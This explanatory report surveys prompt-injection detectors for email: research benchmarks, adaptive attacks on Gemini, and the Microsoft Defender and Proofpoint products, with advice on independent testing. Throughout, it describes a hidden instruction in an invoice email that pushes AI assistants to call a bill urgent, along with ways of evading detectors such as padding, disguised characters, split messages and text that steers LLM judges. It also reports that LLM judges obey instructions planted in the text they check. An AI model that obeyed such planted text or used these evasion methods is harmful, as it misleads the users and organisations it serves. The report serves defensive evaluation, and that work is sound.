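Some detectors use a language model's internal calculations instead of the text. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested one called Attention Tracker in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token, and Attention Tracker measures how the model divides it between the user's request and the outside data. When the data contains an injected instruction, attention tends to shift from the request to the data.

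A gateway can't take this measurement for the clerk's assistant. The assistant runs on its provider's servers, which don't expose its internal activity to a separate mail filter. The clerk also hasn't asked the assistant anything when Harlow's email arrives, so the gateway has no request to compare the email with. Liu also tested a judge that checks an email against the user's request, but a gateway can't use that either without the request.

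A gateway could run its own language model and examine the model's internal activity as it processes the email. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, using an open model that received only the outside text. A classifier trained on 200 examples of the model's internal activity was right 99.6% of the time on text like its training data and 96.9% of the time on the least similar text.

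Those results may not carry over to email. The harmless texts were Wikipedia and news articles, which rarely contain instructions, whereas business mail is full of them, such as "Please pay by Friday." A stand-in model also can't show how the clerk's assistant will behave. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that a signal may show that an injected instruction is present but not whether it controls the response. Detecting that an instruction is present may be enough for a filter that only has to find suspicious mail.

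### A word-frequency detector built for email

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to a spam filter for injected instructions. The detector uses word frequencies, written rules and logistic regression, but no language model.

Most of the training data came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people tried to trick a simulated email assistant that had defenses. The dataset contains about 460,000 attempts from two phases and records how far each one got. Only 0.72% fully succeeded, meaning they reached the assistant, passed the defenses and made the assistant call a tool with the right address and content. The defenses caught about half of the attempts, and another 47% passed them but didn't trigger a tool call.

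The researchers also added BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails and other outside text. For the hard negatives, they used NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore".

The detector has six components:

- a TF-IDF classifier that scores the text as a whole, using words, word pairs and sequences of characters
- separate classifiers that predict whether an attack will reach each stage, such as passing the defenses or triggering a tool call
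- a policy that reduces or removes the influence of the classifier for full success, which had very few examples to learn from
- checks that compare the email with the user's request, for instance to see whether the email asks for a message to be sent when the user did not
- written rules for override phrases, tool commands and disguised text
- a final logistic regression that combines all these signals into one score

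The researchers set two thresholds. The review threshold gave the best overall results on validation data and suits a system where a person checks what the detector flags. The strict threshold keeps false positives on NotInject low and suits a system that blocks an action or asks the user to confirm it.

They report most results as F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

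F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The invented detector from the first section, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 27%, has an F1 of 0.41. With the higher threshold, its recall is 70%, its precision is 67%, and its F1 is 0.68.

At the strict threshold, the full detector had a mean F1 of 0.406 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.216 for the best of five published detectors, a transformer classifier from ProtectAI. The comparison favours the full detector because, unlike the published detectors, it had trained on other examples from some of the test collections.

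A gateway also couldn't use the full version, because the gateway doesn't know what the user will ask. With only the text classifier and the rules, mean F1 was 0.281 and varied widely with the choice of hard negatives for training. Adding the stage classifiers raised mean F1 to 0.348, and the comparison with the user's request accounted for the rest of the improvement.

The researchers also tested gpt-4.1-mini as a judge, without giving it any examples. The model is small and was already old by 2026.

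| | False positives on hard negatives | Recall on NVIDIA's attacks | F1 on BIPIA | F1 on LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, review threshold | 27.7% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.665 |
| Detector, strict threshold | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.732 | 0.665 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, default threshold | 1.5% | 75.2% | 0.630 | 0.919 |

The judge had the higher mean F1 overall, and the biggest difference was on 1,272 attacks that the detector was not trained on, from a collection by the chipmaker NVIDIA. At the review threshold, the detector caught all of these attacks but also flagged more than a quarter of the hard negatives. At the strict threshold, it caught almost none of the attacks. The two versions in the table use slightly different components, but when a version with the same components was tested at both thresholds, the share it caught also fell from 100% to 12.4%. The detector's main advantage is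 that it can run locally, without calling an outside model for every email.

#### Later attacks and hard negatives

Researchers often test a detector by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other, so both parts contain the same kinds of attack. Hashmi and colleagues compared this with training on the first phase of LLMail-Inject and testing on the second, which is closer to what a mail filter faces. F1 for predicting whether an attack would pass the defenses fell from 0.821 with the random split to 0.457 with the split by phase. It fell from 0.527 to 0.077 for predicting a tool call, and from 0.167 to zero for full success. Even with the best possible threshold for the second phase, F1 for full success was 0.024.

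The researchers conclude that the later stages of an attack are easier to learn, but the evidence is weaker than their F1 scores suggest. Once the assistant had called a tool, F1 for predicting whether the address was the attacker's fell only from 0.969 to 0.939. But F1 can be high simply because most of the tool calls had the attacker's address. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how common each outcome is, was 0.625, where guessing would give 0.5.

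The results were more encouraging on the hard negatives in NotInject. A text classifier trained on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA wrongly flagged 65.2% of these prompts. After the researchers added some of them to the training data, it flagged 0.6% of the rest, and its F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the threshold worked much less well. It cut the false positives of a classifier trained on LLMail-Inject alone to about 5%, but the classifier then caught only 36.9% of BIPIA attacks.

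The 0.6% result shows that a classifier can learn not to flag one collection of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. NotInject contains prompts, not emails, and the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. A company that wanted the same improvement on its own mail would need to collect harmless emails that its detector mistakes for attacks.

#### Padding and errors

Spammers have long added innocent words to their mail, so the researchers tried the same with injected instructions. Padding the attacks with random harmless emails did not reduce recall, and padding them with the emails the detector scored as safest had only a modest effect. But an attacker who knew the detector's weights could lower recall at the strict threshold, even with fairly little padding, by repeating the words with the most negative weights. This weakness in the logistic formula is a reason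 to keep a detector's weights secret.

The text classifier had also learned details specific to the LLMail-Inject challenge. The researchers took 500 attacks and replaced three strings typical of the challenge, such as the target email address. Recall fell from 82.4% to 55.4% for the version that used only text and rules, but only from 92.8% to 91.6% for a version that also compared the email with the user's request.

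The researchers examined a sample of the errors. Half of the wrong predictions of full success were attacks with obvious warning signs that failed before the last stage. A mail filter should probably flag those anyway. Another 44% were attacks that the detector missed because they resembled ordinary conversation, especially meeting confirmations. Most false positives on NotInject involved technical instructions, discussions of security or words with more than one meaning, all of which would be common in an IT department's emails.

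### Ready-made detectors on long email threads

Most of these tests used short texts, but an email thread can run to thousands of words. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on long inputs, including 100 email threads written by GPT-5 and real threads from Enron, the energy company whose mail became public during a fraud investigation. The planted instruction told an assistant to include the attacker's link in its summary and was written as if it came from someone with authority, such as an IT administrator. Of six handwritten types of attack, this one worked best on assistants. With GPT-4o as the assistant, it succeeded in 69% of the synthetic threads, while none of the others exceeded 3%.

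| Detector | How it works | False positives, synthetic threads | Recall, synthetic threads | False positives, Enron | Recall, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Reads a model's attention | 43% | 79% | 31% | 50% |
| PIShield | Reads a model's internal activity | 0% | 15% | 0% | 33% |
| DataSentinel | Fine-tuned language model | 77% | 86% | 85% | 93% |
| Known-answer detection | Checks whether a model still completes a test task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
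| Embedding-based detector | Classifies a numerical summary of the text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeBERTa | Transformer classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | Transformer classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard | Transformer classifier | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Transformer classifier | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Six of the nine detectors flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing on both the Enron and the synthetic email threads. None would be usable as a mail filter in this form. PIShield came closest because it raised no false alarms, but it missed two thirds of the attacks in the Enron threads and 85% in the synthetic ones. Across the benchmark, splitting the inputs into smaller pieces led most detectors to miss fewer attacks but flag more harmless texts, and no piece size gave a good balance.

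Prompt Guard 2 flagged nearly every harmless thread here, but it flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless data that AI agents retrieved with their tools in Liu's separate study, and at most about 1% of clean contracts in a test by Heimann and colleagues. The difference may come from how the text was prepared. Liu followed Prompt Guard 2's documentation and split long inputs into pieces of 512 tokens, whereas each detector in the main LongPIBench test appears to have received the whole thread at once. If that is the reason, the same model could flag almost all of a company's long threads or almost none, depending on how the software in front of it divides the mail.

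## What mail security vendors have added since 2025

Most organisations will buy a detector as part of a mail filter. The vendor then decides how to split long threads, which model scores the pieces and where to set the threshold. Proofpoint announced a detector for injected instructions in September 2025, and Microsoft began previewing its own in July 2026. Both companies outline what their detectors examine, but neither gives a recall or false positive rate for injected instructions in its product documents. The percentages they publish are for email threats in general.

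### Microsoft Defender for Office 365

Defender for Office 365 is the paid filter that Microsoft sells on top of the screening every mailbox gets. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) says the filter's prompt injection protection finds and blocks emails whose text tries to manipulate AI assistants. The preview began in early July, and Microsoft postponed general availability from early September to early October. It is unclear whether Microsoft met that date. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes last updated on October 15, lists the feature under July and has no later entry about it. The delay probably makes little practical difference, because the feature needs no set-up and is on by default for every eligible customer.

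Only customers with Defender's Plan 2, which Microsoft includes in its E5 subscriptions, can use the new detector for injected instructions. In July, according to Releasebot, Microsoft added Plan 1 to the cheaper E3 subscription, but Plan 1 does not include the detector.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* says that every shared mailbox receiving outside mail should also have a Plan 2 licence, because Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user has access to. If Harlow Paper sends its bills to a shared accounts address instead of to the clerk, that mailbox needs a licence. The article also mentions a separate Microsoft rule that keeps external mail out of Copilot's answers and doesn't require Plan 2.

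#### What the detector examines

O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026), a guide for administrators, lists the parts of a message that Defender inspects:

- the subject and the body, including the HTML code and its styling
- hidden, invisible or off-screen text
- quoted and forwarded messages further down the thread
- encoded or disguised passages, which Defender normalises first

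The white-text sentence in Harlow's invoice email should therefore reach the detector. The list does not include attachments, although the guide mentions them as a place where attackers hide instructions. It is unclear whether the detector would read the sentence if the attacker moved it from the email into the PDF.

Defender then combines a language model's classification with the signals its filters already use. O365Reports does not explain how, and the method matters most when the invoice comes from the bookkeeper's stolen account. If a familiar sender can lower the injection score, a stolen account lets the attacker avoid the conventional checks and also weakens the new one.

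It is also unclear what Microsoft counts as an attack. Its notice mentions three aims: stealing information, finding out which tools an assistant can use, and exposing its system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it). Harlow's sentence only asks an assistant to call a bill urgent, which serves none of these aims. O365Reports illustrates the feature with an example closer to Harlow's, a supplier's invoice with a hidden instruction to report the bill as already paid and draft a reply confirming it. But the example is the guide's own, and nobody is known to have run it through Defender.

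#### What happens to a flagged message

When Defender identifies an email as an injection, it classifies the email as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. It also adds the label "Prompt Injection Protection" to show which technology led to the verdict. By default, only administrators can view such messages, so the clerk would not know that Harlow's bill had arrived. According to O365Reports, Defender deletes quarantined mail after 15 days unless the organisation has chosen another period.

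Using an existing verdict spares customers from writing new policies, but it also rules out milder responses, such as delivering the message with a warning or putting it in the junk folder. Microsoft describes only blocking, whereas Hashmi and colleagues also set a lower threshold for human review. If blocking is the only response, the company has a reason to set a high threshold, which would let more attacks through.

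The label lets administrators separate these messages from ordinary phishing. In the quarantine list, they have to open each message to see the label, but another Defender tool, Threat Explorer, can filter by it. They can also search mail records with a short query, but those records leave out the message body, as Microsoft notes in its article on the loan emails. Administrators can count the injection verdicts and see who sent the messages, but they cannot search all delivered mail for instructions that the detector missed.

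When Defender wrongly quarantines a legitimate message, Microsoft directs administrators to report it through its submission process. An AI system has handled part of the grading of submitted messages since November 2025, according to a benchmark report by Microsoft (2026). Administrators can also add senders and content to an allow list. Adding Harlow's address would fix a recurring false alarm, but it might also let in an injected instruction sent from the bookkeeper's stolen account.

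### Proofpoint

Proofpoint (2025) announced its detector on September 23, 2025, as part of its Prime Threat Protection product, and expected to release it by the end of that year. The announcement describes attackers who use injected instructions to give the user malicious information, confuse AI-based filters or steal data. The first aim is broad enough to cover Harlow's sentence, but Microsoft's list may not cover it.

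The detector uses several models at once. In an article about injected instructions, Proofpoint describes four components:

- a machine learning model that looks for text that seems out of place and for commands resembling known injections
- a language model that assesses the intent behind the message
- a relationship graph that compares the message with the usual communication between sender and recipient
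- threat intelligence from attack campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers follow

Proofpoint's *AI Threat Detection Platform* adds a fifth, a vision model for images and QR codes. The system then weighs more than 1,000 message attributes to reach a single verdict, and analysts can see the risk score and the signals behind it. Proofpoint says the product blocks injections before they reach the inbox, but gives fewer details than Microsoft about where blocked messages go.

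The relationship graph should help against an invoice from the throwaway domain, but not against one from the bookkeeper's stolen account. Threat intelligence helps when the same attack has already reached other companies, but is unlikely to help against one written for a single clerk. Against an invoice from the stolen account, Proofpoint's detector would therefore depend mainly on the two models that read the text, and the company has not reported how well they recognise injections.

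Daniel Rapp, Proofpoint's chief AI and data officer, told Robb (2025), in *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?*, that the company uses models much smaller than those behind ChatGPT because the detector sits directly in the delivery path, where delays matter. The company updates them every couple of days with the last few hundred million emails it has processed. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, the small and fast Prompt Guard 2 missed far more attacks than GPT-5.5. Proofpoint's models may do far better, especially since the company trains them on real email.

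Frequent updates should help with distribution shift, but how much they help depends on the training examples. Injected instructions have been so rare in email that even several hundred million messages may contain few. A model also can't learn from an attack that nobody has recognised and labelled.

Small models that produce only a score may have another advantage, because they have no chain of reasoning for an attacker to prolong. TechInformed describes a phishing email, found by Proofpoint, that posed as a Gmail password notice and contained hidden text meant to make an AI-based filter reason over and over before reaching a verdict. Proofpoint said this could let the message through undetected. A vendor that uses an LLM judge therefore has to decide what happens to a message when the judge runs out of time.

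Some mail never reaches the detector. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* describes two ways around a gateway placed in front of Microsoft mailboxes. One is Direct Send, a Microsoft feature meant for printers and older software, which accepts unauthenticated messages for users inside the organisation. The other is direct delivery from one Microsoft customer to another. An attacker who used either could send the clerk an injected instruction that Proofpoint's gateway would never score.

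### Signatures that anyone can read

Customers can inspect a written signature, unlike Microsoft's or Proofpoint's models. For example, a rule might flag any email with the name of an AI product in a part of the HTML where legitimate mail rarely has text. It would catch an instruction addressed to Copilot or Gemini there. It would miss Harlow's sentence, which addresses any AI assistant and sits in an ordinary paragraph of white text. It might also flag a software company's newsletter if the template left a product name in an odd place. An administrator or an attacker could work all of this out by reading the rule.

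Microsoft has published a signature of this type for the invisible characters in the loan emails. It recommends also requiring that the sender's domain be built from financial words, for higher precision. The senders largely stopped using the characters in mid-May 2026 but continued the campaign, so the signature no longer matched most of their mail.

Sublime Security combined five signals, including the hidden instruction, to detect the $88,000 invoice campaign. A rule that required all five would raise few false alarms but would miss an email that lacked any one of them, such as one with a visible instruction. A rule that added up the signals could catch that email, but somebody would have to choose the weights and the threshold, and the rule would be harder to check by reading it.

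### What the published percentages count

Proofpoint ends its article about injected instructions with a detection rate of 99.999%. This figure describes the whole platform, not the share of injections that the product catches. Proofpoint's *Core Email Protection* gives the same figure for "advanced email threats", with phishing, business email compromise (fraud by someone posing as a colleague or supplier) and ransomware as examples.

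A filter's overall detection rate is almost useless for judging how well it catches a rare type of attack. If injected instructions made up one in 100,000 threats, a filter could miss all of them, catch everything else and still have a detection rate of 99.999%.

Proofpoint's general false positive figures have the same limitation. The company reports fewer than one false positive in 30 million messages in one place and one in 19.7 million in another. Either rate would be excellent for a whole filter, but neither measures how often the injection detector flags a legitimate email that merely mentions AI assistants.

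Vendors also can only count the misses they find out about. A person who falls for phishing may notice the stolen money or report the message. But if Copilot tells the clerk that Harlow's bill is urgent, the clerk sees what looks like a normal summary and has no reason to report it. So even a vendor that tracked missed injections separately would probably undercount them.

Microsoft's quarterly benchmark does not have a category for injected instructions either. The latest edition covers February to April 2026, before the preview of the new feature began. It compares gateways by the number of high-severity threats they miss before delivery. For products that check mail after Defender, it measures how much more malicious, spam and promotional mail they catch. Defender missed 59% fewer high-severity threats than the next-best gateway.

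Proofpoint reported that, across 696 customer assessments between July 2025 and April 2026, a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft. The company says its method also measures what the other product caught and Proofpoint missed, but its article doesn't give that number. The article divides the advanced threats that reached inboxes protected by Microsoft into phishing (70.5%), malware (22.3%), business email compromise (5.4%) and phone scams (1.8%). These categories add up to 100%, so any injected instructions in the data must have been counted in one of them.

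The two results conflict less directly than they seem to, because each company appears to count the threats that its own systems recognised. Microsoft analysed threat signals for its first benchmark from organisations that used Defender together with one of seven gateways. Proofpoint matches its own threat records with the other product's. An injected instruction that neither company recognised would not appear in either comparison. Proofpoint itself says people shouldn't believe a vendor's report comparing its product with others, "but the data is still valuable."

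Other vendors dispute the benchmarks too. In *Prevention Before the Inbox*, Check Point objects that Microsoft gave it no credit for threats it had stopped before delivery. Check Point prefers a ranking by the research firm Gartner, which placed it first of 14 vendors for core email protection and Microsoft joint eighth. Gartner doesn't sell a competing product, but its data ran only to October 3, 2025, ten days after Proofpoint announced its detector and nine months before Microsoft's preview.

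### What an independent test would need to report

The easiest mistake would be to send a product some emails containing injected instructions, count how many it blocks and call the result recall. Suppose a tester sends the Harlow invoice in four versions and gets these invented results:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| From the throwaway domain | Quarantined | Quarantined |
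| From the bookkeeper's account | Delivered | Delivered |

The product has stopped half of the attacks, but the instruction didn't change any verdict. A test therefore needs to report results for the same email with and without the instruction, and from both trusted and unknown senders. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform used in the loan campaign, told Microsoft that it had made this comparison for invisible characters and that its moderation system gave the same verdicts either way. With Defender, a tester could also check which messages carry the injection label.

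Results would need to be reported separately by whether the instructions are visible or hidden, by where they appear (the body, quoted messages or attachments), and by their aim, from stealing data to slanting a summary. A single average could hide a detector's failure to open PDFs. Results would also be less certain with fewer attacks. If a product catches 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%, and with ten attacks of each type the intervals would be much wider.

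False positives require far more mail. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* legitimate messages, and the messages are independent, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is roughly:

3 / *n*

A tester would need about 750,000 legitimate messages without a single false alarm to show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one message in 250,000, Microsoft's target for ordinary spam filtering. Confirming a rate of one in 19.7 million would take about 59 million messages. No laboratory is likely to have that much real business mail, so the evidence would have to come from customers' own traffic, with someone checking the flagged messages. A smaller test could still use legitimate messages that resemble attacks, such as security newsletters and emails from suppliers who openly ask AI tools to quote an invoice number.

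Proofpoint recommends conditions for comparing products on live mail that would also suit a test of injection detectors. Every product should run over the same period, and the customer should be able to export the raw data and see missed messages from the first day. Vendors should also separate what their software caught automatically from what their staff removed by hand. Because Proofpoint updates its models every couple of days, a test result would need an exact date.

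The attacks should be new to the products. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes an email challenge with a public collection of attacks, and a tester could start there. But several of the researchers work for Microsoft, and any vendor can train on the data, so a high score might show only that the detector had seen the attacks before. Abdelnabi and colleagues also note how little systematic testing there has been against attackers who adapt to a defense. A fixed set of emails doesn't test for this, so the tester should also report how recall changes when attackers can see which messages got through and try again.

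## Why detection rates fall when attackers adapt

Between updates, a detector gives the same email much the same score every time. An attacker whose email it blocks can change the wording and try again, and needs only one version to get through. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the ways someone might phrase the hidden sentence in Harlow Paper's invoice, which asks AI assistants to call the £480 bill urgent. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

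1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a filter misses 10% of emails containing injected instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 44. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer.

A filter can list known malicious links and files, but attackers are unlikely to run out of ways to word a request, and some versions look like normal business mail. Harlow's real bookkeeper might ask the clerk to treat a bill as urgent in the same words an attacker would use with the assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who ran the LLMail-Inject challenge, found that many of the attacks they collected read like ordinary work email. A detector that checks only wording has to either miss such attacks or flag the ordinary emails too.

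An attacker can also test messages in private by buying a mailbox behind the same filter. A paying customer may see more than whether a message arrived. Defender labels the messages it blocks as injections, and Proofpoint shows analysts a risk score, from which an attacker could tell whether a change had helped even if the message was still blocked. The test isn't exact, because the test mailbox's filter has no record of who normally writes to the clerk. This matters less if the attacker is using the bookkeeper's stolen account, because the real filter already has a record of that sender.

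Attackers can change a message in several ways to avoid detection. They can reword the request to remove phrases typical of attacks, or translate it into a language that was rare in the detector's training data. They can disguise characters, which changes the detector's input but leaves the text intelligible to a language model, unless normalisation reverses the disguise. They can put the text in an image, which a detector that processes only typed text will miss. They can also split an instruction across several messages that each look harmless, which can work if the detector scores each message separately and the assistant reads them together.

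### Unfamiliar text

A detector's recall can fall even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a small transformer that caught nearly every attack in text about most subjects, but only 43.5% of attacks in text about programming. *When Benchmarks Lie* treats this kind of distribution shift and deliberate evasion as separate problems and recommends testing for both before a detector is deployed.

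In October 2026, Liu tested fifteen ready-made detectors on text returned by the tools that AI agents call, such as an email search or a list of bank transactions. Injected instructions can arrive in any of this text. Liu used two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which come with the correct tool calls for each task. Replaying those calls without a language model produced outputs that were certain to be clean. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. The study also used BIPIA, the benchmark of planted instructions on which Hashmi and colleagues trained their detector.

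| Collection | Content | Clean texts | Injected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | Software documentation, business emails and web pages | 7,504 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, clean | Outputs from office, travel, banking and messaging tools | 339 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, first attack set | The same kinds of output, with three attack templates | 585 | 432 |
| AgentDojo, second attack set | The same kinds of output, with five other templates | 975 | 720 |
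| τ-bench | Records from a simulated retailer and airline, with attacks in product names | 1,533 | 584 |
| BIPIA | Emails, tables and answers to coding questions | 1,200 | 2,435 |

For each collection with attacks, Liu set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the clean texts. Two small open language models served as judges and, unlike nearly all the detectors, also saw the user's request. The table gives a selection of the recall results.

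| Detector | AgentDojo, first set | AgentDojo, second set | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
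| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A buyer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a detector that missed almost every attack in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard did catch 73.1% of attacks in the first AgentDojo set, but it flagged 20% of the clean outputs.

New attack templates alone did little to lower recall. Ten of the fifteen detectors had higher recall on the second AgentDojo set than on the first, although some templates in the two sets are closely related. The large drops came when the surrounding text changed. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 texts from BIPIA, and its recall on BIPIA stayed at 95.1% even though Liu used only attacks that were absent from its training data. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts.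 PIGuard detected 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the attack appeared in an unfamiliar kind of text.

Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and its training data, but that data included tool outputs with planted instructions, which are similar in form to the benchmarks. Horizon-Labs missed most attacks in BIPIA, which is the closest of the attack collections to a mail filter's work because it includes emails.

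Recall also depended on what the attacker wanted. Sheltron caught 87% of the BIPIA attacks that, like Harlow's hidden sentence, try to change how the assistant answers the user's own request. The Qwen judge caught 1% of them, perhaps because Liu asked it about unrequested actions. When attackers asked for a harmless but unrelated task, PIGuard caught 93% of attacks, the next best detector caught 39%, and the others caught at most 20%.

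These figures come from tests that favored the detectors. Liu chose each threshold using the same clean texts used in the test, whereas a company would have to choose one in advance. The attacks also did not adapt to the detectors, so Liu describes the recall figures as upper bounds.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows that surrounding text can hide an attack. ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.600 when they were surrounded by meaningless padding, but 0.007 when they were in a coherent document of the same length. Changing the threshold could not fix this. When Biswas set it to allow 1% false positives on documents, the detector missed 99% of instructions to change the form of an assistant's output, such as its language. An invoice is also a coherent document, so the same effect might keep a detector from flagging Harlow's hidden sentence.

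### Attackers who can try again

Liu's attackers had one try, but the simulated attackers in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had thousands. These attackers were programs that repeatedly revised an injected instruction based on Gemini's responses. In the tests of defenses, a user had mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation, and an email or calendar event contained an instruction for Gemini to pass it on. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of conversations in which the number leaked and no defense flagged the attack.

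One of the eight defenses was a classifier of retrieved data. For most of the experiments, the researchers used ShieldGemma, a model for moderating harmful content, without training it further on injections. They gave it the conversation, the retrieved text and Gemini's response, and asked whether Gemini had obeyed anyone other than the user. The classifier flagged the exchange if "yes" was more probable than "no". A mail gateway couldn't copy this design exactly, because the assistant has not yet responded when an email arrives.

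The classifier caught between 64% and 89% of attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, depending on the attack method, and about 96% to 98% of attacks on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. To measure false positives, the researchers combined each of 1,000 spam emails that had no injected instructions with ten user requests. The classifier wrongly flagged 82.1% of these combinations with Flash and 31.1% with Pro. The researchers suspect that spam resembles the harmful content that ShieldGemma learned to recognise.

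Those rates are a poor guide to performance on legitimate mail. In a separate test, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on genuine emails while protecting a smaller open model. A company might not mind if an injection detector also blocked spam, but the detector's count of injections would then be almost meaningless because it would include spam.

The researchers next tested the defenses on Gemini 2.0, first with attacks built against an undefended model and then with attacks built against each defense. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attack methods against the four defenses that work as detectors.

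| Defense | What it checks | Attacks built without the defense | Attacks built against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Whether the text is improbable, like a string of random words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Whether Gemini itself recognises an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Whether Gemini obeyed the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Whether Gemini's action fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

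The adapted attacks did at least as well as the unadapted ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of eight defenses and three attack methods. They did worse against the retrieved data classifier with two of the three methods. Shi and colleagues suspect that the classifier gave the attacking programs poor guidance as they searched for better wording. That doesn't make the classifier safe, because an attacker can use whichever version works, so the relevant figure for this classifier is 68.2%.

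Fixed tests can be misleading, as they were for Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injected instructions. Attacks saved from earlier tests had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When the researchers built new attacks against Gemini 2.5, one method reached a 94.6% success rate in the calendar scenario. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, and these exact rates probably don't apply to it. Even between Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, the defenses often had opposite results.

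Both human attackers and automated ones adapt. In LLMail-Inject, participants knew which defenses they faced and received feedback on every attempt. The organisers ran a second phase with stronger defenses and a blocklist that rejected close copies of earlier attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the same detectors on the attacks from both phases that had made the assistant call its email tool.

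| Detector | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Microsoft's text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3, which reads a model's internal activity | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The detector is the same within each row, so the change comes from the attacks. The text classifier, Prompt Shield, lost nearly a third of its recall. Hashmi and colleagues' detector likewise did worse on the second phase after training on the first. TaskTracker improved, so an attack that is harder for one detector may be easier for another. Microsoft used Prompt Shield in production, although it may not be the classifier behind Defender's new feature. A similar weakness affected Microsoft 365 Copilot in the 2025 EchoLeak flaw, which involved a message that Copilot's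 injection classifier did not stop.

### Filters that can take instructions

An LLM judge did best in LLMail-Inject, but unlike a simple classifier, it can follow instructions in the text it checks. Biswas tested this by adding a passage to about 210 malicious texts, vouching for them and telling the judge how to answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 70.8% of the original texts and 80.9% of the altered ones. It missed 31 attacks that it had caught before the change, but caught ten that it had previously missed.

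The same addition made two ordinary classifiers catch far more of the texts. The miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 68.1% to 18.6% for ProtectAI's detector. Neither could follow the added instruction, but both reacted to its vocabulary, which is typical of attacks. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one may be harder to manipulate.

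In June 2026, Scholten and Filar described a real phishing campaign that tried to influence a filter with hidden text written as though it were the AI's own commentary.

One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the classifier's input. The user instruction classifier in the Gemini study received only the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, not the retrieved email or calendar event. An attacker could influence it only by first manipulating Gemini into proposing a misleading action. A gateway can't use this remedy because the email is all it has to classify.

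### How defenders can respond

Defenders can retrain a detector as attacks change. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured the benefit for malware detectors, which face a similar problem. The researchers trained a detector on three months of files and tested it on later months. In the last two months, it caught 96.2% of malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%. The fixed version did worse on unfamiliar malware families, catching between 70% and 96% of their files, depending on the month. A threshold meant to give it 0.1% false positives gave 0.62% in one month. A mail filter's operators could watch for similar drift by tracking how many messages the detector flags.

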